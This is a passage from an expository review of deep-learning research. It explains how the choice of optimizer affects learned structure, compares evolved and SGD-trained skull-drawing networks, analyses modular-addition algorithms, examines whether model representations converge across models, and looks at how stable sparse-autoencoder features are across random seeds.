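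Pascanu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, and the evidence is weak. The networks are tiny, and neither test shows that the change in the representation caused the reduction in forgetting. It is also unclear how the two results fit together, because a representation with fewer dimensions has less room to keep different digits apart.

### SGD and a quasi-Newton method

Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss more directly:

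θ ← θ − H⁻¹∇L(θ)

Newton's method uses H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In a region where the loss curves upwards in every direction, it divides the slope along each principal direction of H by the curvature there, so it takes long steps in flat directions and short ones in sharply curved directions. H is too large to compute for most networks, so quasi-Newton methods estimate its effect from recent gradients.

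In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, on four small networks trained on handwritten digits. They ran each optimiser from 75 random starts per network and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. For each of 300 random pairs of solutions, they looked for a curved path of low loss between the two and recorded the highest loss on it.

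L-BFGS reached a considerably lower training loss than SGD on every network. But in three of the four, the loss rose higher along the paths between L-BFGS solutions than along the paths between SGD solutions. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. L-BFGS also overfitted more. Its test loss was similar to SGD's if training stopped at the best moment, but rose sharply afterwards in the same three networks.

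The SGD and L-BFGS runs differed in more than their use of curvature. SGD used batches of 64 images and L-BFGS used the whole training set, so some of the difference between their solutions may come from batch noise. L-BFGS also searched for the best step size at every step, so no fixed stability limit kept it out of sharp minima. Yu and Morozov compared weights, not representations, and two solutions can be far apart in weight space merely because their hidden units are in a different order.

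### Why Muon loses the simple-first order

Muon changes the order in which a network learns, as the table of living things from the previous section illustrates. In that example, the learned amount of a distinction with strength s was a = pq, where p and q are its weights in the two layers. Under gradient descent, p grew at the rate q(s − pq), so it barely grew while q was tiny.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified Muon without momentum and with exact factorisation. It sets every nonzero strength in the update to 1, so the factor q(s − pq) disappears:

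dp/dt = 1 and dq/dt = 1, as long as pq < s

Each distinction therefore starts near zero, grows as a = t², and is complete at t = √s. The search doesn't slow down near the saddle points, because a small gradient no longer means a small step.

| Pattern in the data | Strength s | Gradient descent: half learned | Simplified Muon: fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| what all four living things share | 2.65 | 1.49τ | 1.63 |
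| animals or plants | 1.73 | 2.15τ | 1.32 |
| canary or salmon, oak or rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 1.00 |

(The two columns use different units of time, so only the order within each column matters. Gradient descent starts from a = 0.001.) The finest distinctions now finish first.

The hidden representation also develops differently with simplified Muon. Until t = 1, all the patterns have the same amount a, and all the living things are equally far apart, so the canary is as far from the salmon as from the oak. The grouping into animals and plants appears only afterwards, as the stronger patterns continue to grow. With gradient descent, the network at one stage half predicted that salmon fly. With simplified Muon, its output for "a salmon flies" drops to −0.26 at t = 1 and then returns to zero, so the network exaggerates the difference between salmon and canary before it has fully learned what they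 share.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar change in linear self-attention. Gradient descent from small initial weights brings attention heads into use one at a time, whereas a simplified version of Muon trains them all together. In a simulation with 20 heads and data with only two directions to learn, gradient descent used only as many heads as the task required, and Muon used all 20.

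Adam is harder to analyse because it adjusts each weight separately, which mixes the patterns. But in a diagonal linear network, the sign-only version of Adam updates the weights exactly as simplified Muon does. Adam therefore probably also loses, at least in part, the tendency to learn simple patterns first.

### Learning a structure that several tasks share

A network that learns everything at once may learn separate solutions to tasks that could share one. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that has seven input sources, seven output sources and one hidden layer. Every source uses its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed output vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output source.

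The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also got the 35 unseen combinations right, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is enough for the task. The Muon network got most of the unseen combinations wrong, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gradient that each component of the hidden layer receives. A component that serves many combinations receives a larger gradient than one that serves a single combination, so it grows faster under gradient descent, and the network learns the shared solution. Muon makes all components grow at the same speed, so the outcome depends on other factors, such as the random starting weights.

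They then trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that go round a cycle of eight numbers in equal steps. For instance, a step of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and they tested the network on a step of −2. The network trained with SGD predicted the new sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2. The network trained with Muon did poorly, and it used its two heads more equally.

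The transformer result depends heavily on the setup. SGD also failed the test when Dragutinović and colleagues switched from squared error to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation (which rescales the activity in each layer), or added the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers. Language models normally use all three. Adam and AdamW failed in the original setting too. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a network finds a shared rule, but it provides little evidence about Muon's effect in a language model.

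Another test supports the explanation based on the order of learning. When Dragutinović and colleagues switched on the weights gradually, one head after another, a network trained with AdamW did learn the unseen step, though the result varied a lot with the learning rate. Presenting the data in stages did not help Muon.

### Misleading features

A preference for simple solutions can also be harmful, as Shah and colleagues showed experimentally. In *The Rich and the Simple* (NeurIPS 2025), Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues compared this preference in Adam and SGD. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate two classes of points whose best boundary is curved. Gradient descent settled on a nearly straight boundary, while Adam learned more varied features and came closer to the best boundary. Adam also did better on several datasets with spurious features, which predict the label in training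 but not elsewhere.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that the advantage can go either way. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, at a position that indicated the label. A network could then identify the digit from its shape, the pixel or both. To see which it used, they tested it on pictures with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

SGD relied on the shape for much longer than Muon and still favoured it at the end of training. Muon started using the pixel earlier and ended up favouring it. With a brighter pixel, the ranking of the two optimizers reversed. The simple-first order could explain both results. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps when that feature is the right one. When the pixel is bright enough, the misleading feature is stronger, so learning both at once is safer.

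Changing the optimiser changed the network's behaviour more than its representation. A linear probe on the last hidden layer could recover both the digit's shape and the pixel's position, whichever optimiser had trained the network. But the output depended on different concepts under different optimisers, so finding a concept with a probe would not have shown whether the network used it.

### Rare facts

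Learning everything at the same speed helps when there is no shared rule to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, studied how networks memorise facts such as where a certain organisation is located. They model this memory as a matrix that turns a vector for the question into a vector for the answer:

W = Σ (answer vector k)(question vector k)ᵀ

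If the vectors for different facts are at right angles, each fact has its own direction. The gradient is stronger along the directions of common facts than along those of rare ones, but Muon makes these strengths equal.

Suppose there are 1,000 facts, and a fifth of them make up 80% of the training data. A common fact then appears 16 times as often as a rare one. Suppose also that the network starts from zero and takes one step of gradient descent, just long enough to give the right answers to common facts a probability of 99%. The right answer then scores about 11.5 higher than the wrong ones for a common fact, but only 0.72 higher for a rare one. That gives the right answer to a rare fact a probability of only 0.2%. One step of Muon can raise the probability to about 99% for both common and rare facts.

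Wang and colleagues prove that this balance holds for Muon with any code that represents the facts as vectors at right angles. Adam without its averages is as balanced as Muon if every fact uses separate coordinates, but it can be very uneven if facts share coordinates.

Wang and colleagues used SGD, Adam and Muon to train a transformer with 160 million weights on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. All three methods reached nearly perfect accuracy on questions about the people who appeared often. Adam did better than SGD on questions about the rare ones, and Muon did clearly better than Adam. Muon's weight matrices also had more even strengths than Adam's, with less variation between seeds.

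In a separate experiment on ordinary web text, most of the benefit came from particular parts of the model. After 10,000 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that determine what information is passed on gave 94% of this improvement, while using it only for the matrices that determine which tokens the information comes from gave 9%. Earlier research had found that transformers store facts in the first group, so this result fits the explanation, although a lower loss on web text doesn't by itself show that the model learned more facts.

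### Two networks that draw the same skull

The largest reported difference in internal structure comes from a search that doesn't use gradients. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture.

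This makes the networks unusually easy to inspect. The picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so one can draw its activity as a picture too.

The first skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made the next 15 by randomly changing the networks behind them. NEAT starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections. It also chooses each unit's activation function from a set that includes sine waves and bell curves. Picbreeder set no target, so visitors could change their plans whenever something interesting turned up.

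Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with SGD to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The two skulls look the same. (SGD could not reproduce the picture with the original, irregular wiring.)

The networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, the left and right halves mirror each other from the early layers onwards, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct patterns. In the SGD network, the units show irregular patchworks with far more distinct patterns, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

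Changing one weight at a time shows why this might matter. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth, another makes the skull wink, and most changes leave a recognisable skull. In the SGD network, changing a single weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they published the changes for every weight.

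Network A from the first section, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has the same weakness on a small scale. Its function is symmetric because two separate units happen to have equal output weights, and changing only one of these weights breaks the symmetry. A network with a single unit that computes |x₁ − x₂| represents the same function, but changing its output weight rescales both sides equally, so the function stays symmetric.

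Kumar and colleagues still found the difference between the two networks when they looked at the main directions of variation in the hidden activity, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These tests matter because the SGD network could have an orderly representation along directions that don't line up with single units. They also found the difference when they trained networks with ReLU units only, and with two other Picbreeder pictures.

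### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes one concept, such as the shape of the skull's two halves, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and separate concepts don't interfere.

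They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations in large models too, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and further learning. As a possible sign, they report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. This is weak evidence, because a single adding mechanism could also give inconsistent answers if the model parsed the two questions differently, and the test did not examine the model's internal workings.

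The skull experiment shows that two networks can produce identical output at every pixel and still have very different internal structure. This is a stronger result than the one for XOR networks A and B, whose outputs match only on the four training examples. The experiment has serious limits as evidence about SGD, because each network draws a single picture and is tiny by modern standards. The networks also differed in more than the search method, since evolution built its wiring and weights together, while SGD used a converted version of a finished architecture.

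Human selection is probably the biggest difference. Every new picture on Picbreeder came from random changes to a parent network. A network that gave recognisable pictures when randomly changed would have been more likely to leave interesting descendants, so selection could favour the property tested by changing single weights. The loss used for SGD had no term that rewarded this property.

Kumar and colleagues don't attribute fractured representations to gradients themselves. They expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce them too, and suggest that SGD might avoid them if it were used to search for novelty. Their comparison can't show whether gradient descent or the fixed target is responsible.

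### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with vision-language models, which process pictures and text. Ten of these models worked in parallel on a shared archive. In each session, a model started from random networks or a published picture, selected parents for 20 generations and published one result with a title.

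The automated system produced recognisable pictures, but Earle and colleagues judge the human archive to be more evocative and more diverse. Human visitors took bigger leaps. One of their lines of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car, whereas the models reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Selection by the models scored 0.087 for how well the archive covered 1,824 common nouns, and random selection scored 0.080. Giving the models many different personalities made the archive more varied, but noisy and nondescript pictures also spread through it.

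Earle and colleagues tried to reproduce the conditions of Picbreeder, and they measured the pictures and their ancestry. They did not try to reproduce the quality of the networks' representations. But their system can repeat the evolutionary search many times under controlled conditions, which the original website could not. Applying the same single-weight test to the resulting networks could show whether orderly structure depends on who does the selecting.

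### Connectivity and depth

The evolved networks also have far fewer connections than the layered networks that SGD trains. To test how much this contributes to the difference in representation, Do, Shah and colleagues (*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, 2026) kept the evolved wiring, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained them with Adam. Many hidden units then showed left–right symmetry, though the structure was less orderly than in the original and depended on the training settings. So part of the difference that Kumar and colleagues found comes from the architecture.

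Do and colleagues also found a way to get a sparser network without knowing the evolved network. They compare the activity patterns of the units in each layer, remove one unit from each pair whose patterns are too similar, train the remaining units further and repeat. In one example, this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer, more symmetric patterns.

To measure the effect, they change each nonzero weight slightly and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows a skull. The compositional score is the share of weights for which the answer is yes. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three other methods scored zero, so the score depends on which connections remain. For each of the three Picbreeder pictures they tested, the score also peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with more or fewer.

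The score is an imperfect measure, as Do and colleagues acknowledge. A weight with no visible effect can score as high as one that neatly changes the mouth, so a high score shows robustness but not necessarily separate concepts. The method also has a narrow range. The orderly structure disappeared when one network had to draw three pictures.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. They argue that at the best width and depth, nearly all low-loss weights are compositional, so any search must find them. But their formula gives only an upper limit on that share. For a picture built from seven parts with two inputs each, the limit is less than two in a billion at the supposed best width and depth.

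### Does Muon help or harm structure?

Do and colleagues report that Muon reached a lower training loss and higher compositional scores than Adam, and they conclude that better minima have better structure. Dragutinović and colleagues found that networks trained with Muon missed structure that networks trained with SGD learned. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare Muon with different optimizers. Adam also failed in the cycle task. Muon could lead to better structure than Adam and still be worse than SGD.

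Pruning may also hide a weakness of Muon. If Muon learns the same thing in several places, removing similar units can merge the copies afterwards. A low loss cannot be the whole explanation, because SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly in the task with seven sources, but only SGD found the shared solution.

The results on rare facts fit this explanation. Muon learns weak directions as fast as strong ones, which helps with unrelated facts because each needs its own direction. But a shared rule needs one direction to serve many cases, and Muon removes the head start that gradient descent gives such a direction. Whether Muon helps therefore depends on how much of the data consists of separate facts and how much follows common rules, and language contains plenty of both.

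Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train large language models reliably with SGD, so the practical choice is usually between Adam and Muon. The evidence on rare facts favours Muon, but they also cite a 2026 study in which GPT-2 memorised more with Muon than with Adam or SGD. The extra memorisation could be an unwanted side effect of learning rare facts, or the two could be the same ability.

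A harder conflict remains between Muon and Shampoo. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient G = UΣVᵀ in place of its running sums, its update becomes

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

which is simplified Muon. Yet Pascanu and colleagues found a lower effective rank with Shampoo than with SGD, while Dragutinović and colleagues found a higher one with simplified Muon. Shampoo's running sums may matter, since they shrink its steps over time. The two groups also measured different things, the first the hidden activity and the second a weight matrix, on unrelated tasks. Training the same network with both optimisers and measuring both ranks would show which of these differences is responsible.

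## Whether separate training runs learn the same concepts

Two networks with the same architecture, data and optimiser can still end at different weights, because different random seeds give them different starting weights. Comparing the weights one by one reveals little, since reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not what it computes. Researchers therefore compare the procedures that networks carry out and how their internal representations arrange the inputs. The clearest cases are small networks that learn to add, because researchers can work out most of the procedure these networks use.

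### Adding numbers on a circle

In addition modulo n, sums wrap round after n − 1, like hours on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Networks that learn this task place the numbers on circles, with the number a at the angle

θ_a = 2πfa/n

The whole number f is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round the circle. With n = 12 and f = 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face, so 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°.

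The "clock" procedure adds the two angles. The sum is 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. A network stores a point as a cosine and a sine, so adding angles requires multiplication:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which is highest for the right answer. With one frequency the lead is small. In the example, the right answer, 2, has a score of 1, while the answers 1 and 3 each have a score of 0.87. If the network adds the scores from a second circle with f = 5, the right answer has a total score of 2 and no other answer has a total above 1.

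Neel Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in a small transformer, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). (Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data.) Networks trained from four other random seeds learned the same procedure, each with three or four key frequencies. Removing those frequencies from the output made the networks perform worse than chance, and removing everything else improved their performance.

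Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described another procedure, the "pizza", in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which requires only addition. The table shows both procedures applied to pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 12.

| Pair | Angles | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
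| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30° | 1 |
| 2 + 0 | 60°, 0° | 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 60° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 150°, 270° | 60° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 120°, 300° | 60° | none | 0 |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, and doubling their direction gives 60° again. The exception is the last pair, whose numbers are exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself and has no direction to double. This cannot happen with an odd modulus, and a pair whose midpoint is near the centre at one frequency usually has one farther out at another.

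Zhong and colleagues reported that networks switched abruptly between the two procedures as their width and attention strength changed. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel. These results looked like a counterexample to the idea that similar networks learn similar solutions to the same task.

### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem modulo n into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. The sum 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 with those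 remainders, so the answer modulo 12 is 2.

Circles can also sort numbers by remainder. With n = 12 and f = 4, each step moves 120° round the circle, so there are only three positions, one for each remainder after division by 3. With f = 3 there are four. A prime modulus such as 59 has no frequencies that sort numbers into exact groups like these, but a hidden unit still responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each unit narrows the answer down to one group, and the output layer picks the number that best fits all the groups.

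They also calculate how many frequencies this needs. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of 90% and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough when n = 59, and nine are enough when n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

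To test the idea, McCracken and colleagues replaced the activity of hidden units with fitted waves. In plain feed-forward networks of up to four layers, waves in a and b alone kept accuracy at 100%. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. The evidence for a shared template is good, but networks that share it can still differ in many ways, for example in their frequencies and in how their units combine the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. They conjecture that the template extends to other mathematical groups, such as permutations, but they haven't tested most of them.

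Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim. They look at all the first-layer units with the same frequency together. Before its ReLU, such a unit computes approximately

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ are fixed for each unit. If they are equal, the expression becomes

cos φ (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

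Every unit then uses the same two numbers in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. Together, the inputs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the units need four numbers, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The circle of the ideal clock procedure cannot arise at this stage in either case.

The trained networks matched this calculation. In both a "clock" network and a "pizza" network published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a frequency and formed a disc. Across hundreds of networks with n = 59, the phases had nearly the same distribution in both types. On a scale where 0 means identical, the two types differed by 0.02, and both differed by about 0.1 from a simpler network that adds the vectors for the two numbers. The circle appeared only in later layers or in the output.

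This makes a strong case that the clock and pizza networks do not differ in the way Zhong and colleagues thought. A fourth type of network, which received the vectors for the two numbers side by side, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of solution because the disc is a projection of the torus. That classification is generous, since the projection can lose information. For example, the pairs 4 + 10 and 1 + 7 on the 12-hour circle have different sums and different positions on the torus, but the same midpoint.

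### What still depends on the seed

The frequencies still vary between training runs. When the modulus n is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor preserves the addition table but can change any frequency into any other, so no frequency is better than another over the full table. With n = 59, there are 29 frequencies and 23,751 ways to choose four of them. For n = 66, which is not prime, McCracken and colleagues found that networks tended to use frequencies that sort the numbers into exact groups.

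The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number use every available frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of 512 hidden units used a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 that exist for the modulus. Networks with a trainable vector for each number, or with a second hidden layer, use only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

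Two networks that use different frequencies produce different scores even when both get every answer right. The waves for two different frequencies are uncorrelated over all possible answers, so two perfect networks with no frequency in common would have uncorrelated scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.446 between the scores of networks trained from different seeds for n = 31. If all frequencies were equally strong, two such networks would share a little under half of their frequencies. Correlations between networks trained with different learning rules were similar, from 0.427 to 0.467, so on this task changing the learning rule made no more difference to the scores than changing the seed.

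### The Platonic representation hypothesis

For models of images and text, nobody knows the right procedure in advance, so researchers compare the models with each other. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model trains on images and another on text.

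The activities of two such models have different numbers of dimensions, so one cannot compare them directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which samples lie close together. Their samples were images with captions. For each pair i, they found the k nearest neighbours of the image in the vision model, N_X(i), and the k nearest neighbours of the caption in the language model, N_Y(i). The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

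score = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Suppose k = 2, and the nearest neighbours of a salmon are a trout and a cod in one model but a trout and a canary in the other. One of the two neighbours matches, so the salmon contributes ½ to the score. The score is 1 if all neighbours match. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, for which unrelated models would score about 0.01. The score was higher for more capable language models.

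Other measures compare the whole arrangement. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y each hold one model's activity, with one row per sample and the average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

### Correcting the scores for size

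Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to their representations. One reason is width. Suppose two networks each have d units, and their activities on n samples are independent random numbers. Their CKA is then about

d/(n + d)

Without bias correction, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives unrelated networks a higher score the wider they are. With 1,024 samples, two networks with independent random activations score about 0.5 if each has 1,024 units and about 0.89 if each has 8,192. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of samples.

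Deeper networks can also score higher because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the samples so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they take the score τ that only about 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is

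max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score. If s is 0.6 and shuffled data can easily reach 0.5, the calibrated score is only 0.2.

They applied this to 204 combinations of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text from Wikipedia. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
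|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | neighbours of each sample | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge in their local neighbourhoods, but that there is little evidence their global geometry converges. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not zero, but the calibrated CKA scores showed no systematic increase with model size. Comparisons of video and language models gave the same pattern. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agree on which samples are close together but not on the distances between them.

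### Neighbours and distances

That last result suggests a different interpretation. CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differ in scale and in what they compare. CKA depends on distances or similarities between samples, while the neighbour score depends only on which samples are linked. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences.

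They needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n samples with the smallest total length. Their global score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 combinations, all the tree and neighbour scores were significant after calibration. Both scores generally rose with model capability, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968.

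They then gave less weight to shared links with different lengths:

weight = exp(−|ln(D_X/D_Y)|/τ)

D_X and D_Y are the rescaled lengths in the two models. The symbol τ now stands for the tolerance, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| Tolerance τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
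| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is automatic, because the weights can only lower the scores. A more informative result is that scores also rose less steeply with capability as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which samples are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are. Local and global results differed mainly under very strict tests. At a tolerance of 0.0001, 89.7% of the neighbour scores were still significant, compared with 40.2% of the tree scores.

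The distinction between links and distances is convincing, but the minimum spanning tree is a weak test of global structure. It always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two scores therefore overlap by construction, which may explain much of their correlation.

The choice of samples also matters. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of samples from 1,024 to a million but kept the neighbourhoods small, the link with language-model capability became much weaker. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, while ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Two models may agree that a salmon resembles other fish but not on which of a thousand fish pictures it resembles most. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found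 that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, a vision model and a language model agreed far less than two models of the same kind.

### Sparse autoencoders

Similarity scores compare whole representations and do not identify the concepts in them. Single units are often little help, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks that search the activity of a trained model for concept directions. A sparse autoencoder turns the model's activity h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activity from it:

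z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². To keep z sparse, some versions penalize its size, and the TopK version sets all but the k largest entries to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and its column of W_dec is a candidate concept direction.

The model's weights stay fixed, so any difference between seeds comes from how the autoencoder finds directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this difference is large. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data and changed only the seed. They then paired the features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, since features have no fixed order. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity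 of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap increased with training time and decreased with the number of features.

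Many of the features that were not shared had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, though on average they were harder to explain than the shared ones. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the autoencoder's non-convex loss. They recommend treating the features as one useful way to divide up the model's activity, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

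### Unstable features in a shared subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what happens to the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature they counted how many other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. (These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models, larger autoencoders and a rule that also involved the encoder.)

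Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Automatic explanations of the unstable features mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for the stable features. The stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

Two runs can find the same plane in a network's activity without sharing any features. Suppose one run describes the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Non-negative combinations of either set can reach every point in the plane, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5, so no feature counts as shared.

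Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable features of different runs span similar directions. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. The unstable features also had a lower effective rank than the stable ones, at 59–65% of the available dimensions compared with 80–81%.

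A subspace of that size is still large, so "the same subspace" is a much weaker claim here than in the example with a plane. The result was clearer in a test on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. A shared subspace can therefore produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it need not explain all of those in real models.

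Longer training did not remove the problem. Between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%. The type of autoencoder made a larger difference:

| Type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
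| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

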